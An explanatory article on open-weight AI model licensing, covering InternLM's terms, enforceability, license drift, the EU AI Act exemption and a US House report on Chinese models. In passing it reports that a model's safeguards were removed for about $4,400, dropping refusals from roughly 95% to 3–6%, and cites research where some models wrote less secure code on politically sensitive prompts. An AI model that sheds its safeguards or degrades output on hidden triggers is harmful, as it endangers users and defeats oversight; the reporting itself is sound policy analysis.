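The Open Source Initiative won't approve a license that excludes any field of activity, however harmful. Supporters of standard terms also value their familiarity. The open source lawyer Richard Fontana, quoted in TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, considers Apache 2.0 a good license for weights because people in both software and AI know and understand it. Custom clauses are harder to interpret. A license for the image generator Stable Diffusion, quoted in Henderson and Lemley's *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others",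 and a cartoonist who uses it to mock a minister has arguably disparaged someone. The law firm Cooley's guide *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) tells businesses to look at the license before copyright or regulation, because custom terms can demand much more than keeping notices.

Supporters of RAILs can reply that vagueness is a drafting problem. Chae and colleagues want a standard use policy, so that companies would not have to study a different list for each model. They also cite earlier work arguing that a developer should restrict only conduct that society already broadly condemns, in clear and proportionate terms. Such terms would protect the cartoonist. But much widely condemned conduct is already illegal, so such a list would add less to the law.

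A third view is that the license matters little for safety, because nobody can recall weights once people have copied them, and a license clause will not stop someone who is prepared to strip out a model's safeguards. In a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen of two US House committees warn that anyone can do this to a new model by the Chinese company Zhipu for a few thousand dollars. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary on the news site Bot Mutiny, gives an estimated cost of $4,400 and reports that the share of harmful requests the model refused fell from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

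Chae and colleagues concede that lawsuits will rarely work and suggest other ways to use the license terms. Download pages could require users to acknowledge the terms, users could report violations, and sites such as Hugging Face could remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. These measures might well hamper a business that openly sells a harmful product. But a hosting site can adopt most of them under its own rules, even for a model under Apache 2.0.

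### Can a developer enforce its terms?

A license normally works through copyright. Anyone who breaks its conditions loses permission to copy the work, and the owner can sue for infringement. A US appeals court accepted this argument for open source software in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008).

Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects model weights. US copyright law requires a human author, and although engineers choose the training data and method, the training process sets the individual numbers. The US Copyright Office has compared prompting an AI system to instructing a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think the comparison could apply to training too. Copyright also excludes processes and methods of operation, and weights may be purely functional in that sense.

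Some arguments favor copyright protection for model weights. Copying a compiled program is infringement even though people cannot read its code, and people who download weights copy the whole file. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* considers whether high-level control over training could make someone an author, but finds the functional nature of weights a harder obstacle to copyright. Courts have not settled the question. Scholars have raised similar doubts about protection under Canadian and EU law, but a suit by Shanghai AI Laboratory might depend on Chinese law and could have a different outcome.

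Without copyright, a developer would have to rely mainly on contract, which binds only people who agreed to it. If one person accepts the terms, downloads a model and uploads a copy elsewhere, whoever downloads that copy hasn't agreed to the terms. Even the first person might not be bound, because US courts are often reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to.

Some contract terms could also fail because federal copyright law overrides state contract law where a contract amounts to private copyright. Henderson and Lemley think bans on harmful use are more likely to survive this challenge than bans on training a competing model. A requirement that commercial users pay would also survive in many US courts, and a commercial restriction like InternLM's might too.

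Normally, only the developer could sue over a breach of the license. The victim of a faked nude image, for example, isn't a party to the license of the model that produced it. Developers also have a reason not to sue, because many of them trained their models on text scraped from websites, sometimes against those sites' terms, and a ruling that strengthened such terms could be used against them.

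As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued for damages or for an order to stop a breach of its model terms. Developers had suspended some accounts, but that doesn't work against people who run the weights on their own machines. Stable Diffusion's makers didn't sue the people who used it to create sexual images of others without consent, although the license terms would have prohibited that use. San Francisco's City Attorney did sue companies behind websites that misused open models in this way, but did so under California's business law and didn't need to rely on the model's license.

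Even breaches by well-known companies can be hard to spot. In March 2026, according to Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*, the Japanese company Rakuten launched a model built on DeepSeek V3 after deleting its MIT license file. That month Anysphere also released Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor, without crediting the Chinese model it was built on, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The public found out only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Yuskeselieva (2026), in *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, blames cloud delivery, which hides the license from customers without removing the legal obligations. A small fraud operation running a model on rented servers would be much harder to notice than Composer 2, which had more than a million daily users at launch.

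### InternLM's application as a safety check

Shanghai AI Laboratory could refuse a commercial license to any company that applied, but the company could still get the weights.

The application had one legal advantage over a use policy on a website. A company that applied for a license and accepted it had clearly agreed to its terms, so the laboratory could probably enforce them as a contract even if copyright doesn't cover weights. But this worked mainly against companies that had identified themselves, so it did little to stop someone who downloaded the weights anonymously to write scam messages.

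It is unknown whether the laboratory screened applicants for safety. The questionnaires and licenses it sent out, or any record of a refusal, might show whether it did.

A list of commercial users could have been useful for safety even without screening, because the laboratory could have warned them if it found a dangerous flaw in a model. InternLM3's Apache 2.0 license doesn't require companies to identify themselves, so the laboratory would have to post a public notice and hope they saw it.

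### How often license terms get lost

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, measured how often license terms disappear when programmers build on a model, which they call license drift. They took 9,112 Hugging Face models with more than 20 likes and searched GitHub for Python files that named them. An automated check then excluded files that didn't run a model, such as those that only mentioned one in a comment. This left 6,999 models and 136,375 GitHub projects. They scanned the projects for licenses and compared the results with the models' licenses.

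A study of 362,424 links between a model's license and a project's license found conflicts in 35.5% of them. In about 85% of the conflicts, the model had a license written for machine learning, often with use restrictions, and the project had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of the links from models with machine learning licenses led to a project with the same type of license.

The 35.5% depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Under a set of EU rules, the rate is 3.2%, and under rules from an earlier study it is 1.1%. Jewitt and colleagues get a higher figure because they include a common condition of machine learning licenses, which requires an application to come with the model's original terms. They have good reason to include it, since Llama's license has such a condition. But a programmer who puts an MIT license on a project may mean it to cover only the project's own code. If the program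 downloads the model from Hugging Face when it runs, the project doesn't contain the weights.

The study is therefore weak evidence that a third of these links involve a license breach, but better evidence that people who read only a project's license will often miss the restrictions on the model inside.

Relabeling is harder to excuse when somebody publishes a modified model, because the new files contain the original developer's weights in altered form. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced licenses from parent models to their descendants on Hugging Face. It found that when the license on a descendant of Google's Gemma models changed, the new license was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which includes Gemma's use restrictions. Someone who downloaded a fine-tuned InternLM2 with the wrong license tag would likewise not know that commercial use required an application.

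### Which licenses qualify for the EU exemption?

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies and institutes that provide general-purpose AI models but waives some of those duties for models under a free and open-source license. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) explained which licenses qualify.

Under the guidelines, a license must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. It can require people to give credit or to share modified versions on the same terms. A license does not qualify if it allows only research or noncommercial use, bans redistribution, requires extra permission above a user threshold, or requires a separate commercial license for specific uses. The provider must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, and must not monetize the model.

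InternLM's application terms would almost certainly fail, because companies needed a separate license for commercial use, even though that license was free. The application form probably wouldn't qualify as the user verification that the Commission allows for security, because the Commission allows it as a condition of access, and people could download InternLM's weights without the form. The form could also count as monetization if it asked for personal data, such as a contact person's name, unless the laboratory used the data only for the model's security.

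The Commission lists user thresholds among the terms that disqualify a license, so Llama 4's license does not qualify, even though most companies can use the model for free. Apache 2.0 does, but a provider that uses it must still meet the conditions on publication and monetization.

| Duty under the AI Act | Application terms or a user threshold | Apache 2.0, if the other conditions are met |
|---|---|---|
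| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Applies | Waived |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Applies | Waived |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based outside it | Applies | Waived |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |

The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, whose providers must meet all five duties and further ones on safety and security. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. InternLM3 is well below that. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each training token, its 8 billion weights and 4 trillion tokens come to about 2 × 10^23 operations. That is still above 10^23, the level at which a model that generates language usually counts as general-purpose, according to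 the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. For models already on the EU market by then, which would include InternLM3, Article 111 of the Act, as passed in 2024, gives providers until August 2027 to comply. Intern-S1-Pro came out in February 2026, so it gets no extension. The amount of computation used to train it is unconfirmed, so it is unclear whether it qualifies for the exemption.

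A RAIL might qualify for the exemption even though the Open Source Initiative would reject it. In its guidelines, the Commission accepts safety terms that restrict use where there is a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if they are proportionate and don't single out particular groups. But it also says there that a license should restrict use only to ensure credit and sharing on similar terms. A laboratory whose license forbids many uses therefore could not be sure of qualifying.

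The Commission kept the duty to summarize training content because an open-source license doesn't necessarily reveal much about the data. For example, according to the European Open Source AI Index, Intern-S1-Pro's training code and data sources are missing and its model card has only surface-level information, though a preprint and some hardware details are available. A publisher that wants to know whether the model was trained on its textbooks needs the training summary, which the license doesn't entitle it to.

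Other developers withhold much the same information. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

### Chinese models in American companies

The House chairmen's report, published on 20 November 2026, is about American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. According to Bot Mutiny, Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on servers in the US, including for an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. DoorDash told the committees that it had made significant use of 25 Chinese model families. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models.

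The chairmen compare this to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion program to replace. They argue that models are harder to trace than equipment because a company can download one, rename it and build it into other products. A permissive license makes this easier by letting companies use a model without contacting the developer. Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had not paid one. InternLM's application terms would have produced a list of commercial users, but a Chinese laboratory would have held that list, so it would have done little to reassure the committees.

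The chairmen also fear that companies will come to depend on these models and then face worse terms, since some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate. Apache 2.0 gives companies that use InternLM3 real protection because the license is irrevocable, but they may still need to switch if they want a better model. Switching sounds much easier than replacing Huawei's equipment. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses to a new model almost immediately.

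The license offers no protection against the report's security concerns. According to Bot Mutiny, the chairmen cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A company would have to test for that itself, and the model comes without any warranty under Apache 2.0.

Few have replied directly to the report. Smalley (2026) requested comment from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere for *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, but none responded immediately. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supported the report and told Smalley that companies will always neglect security to save money.

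In September, US agencies accused six Chinese developers of copying the abilities of American models by collecting their outputs on an industrial scale. The chairmen rely on this accusation as part of their evidence when they argue that China's progress rests partly on stolen work. China's foreign ministry had already rejected the accusation as "unfounded accusations and smears", according to *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026).

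The main arguments against restricting open weights also predate the report. In July, Nvidia organized an open letter opposing limits on them. OpenAI and Google signed within days, but Anthropic did not, according to Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic did oppose a blanket ban, though Masnick thinks its position would still ban what makes these models good. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it.

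The chairmen want the US to build its own open-weight models, but they object to models from China. They would bar those models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process. If Congress adopted that rule, a federal contractor would have to stop using InternLM3 for government work, even though its Apache license would still be valid.
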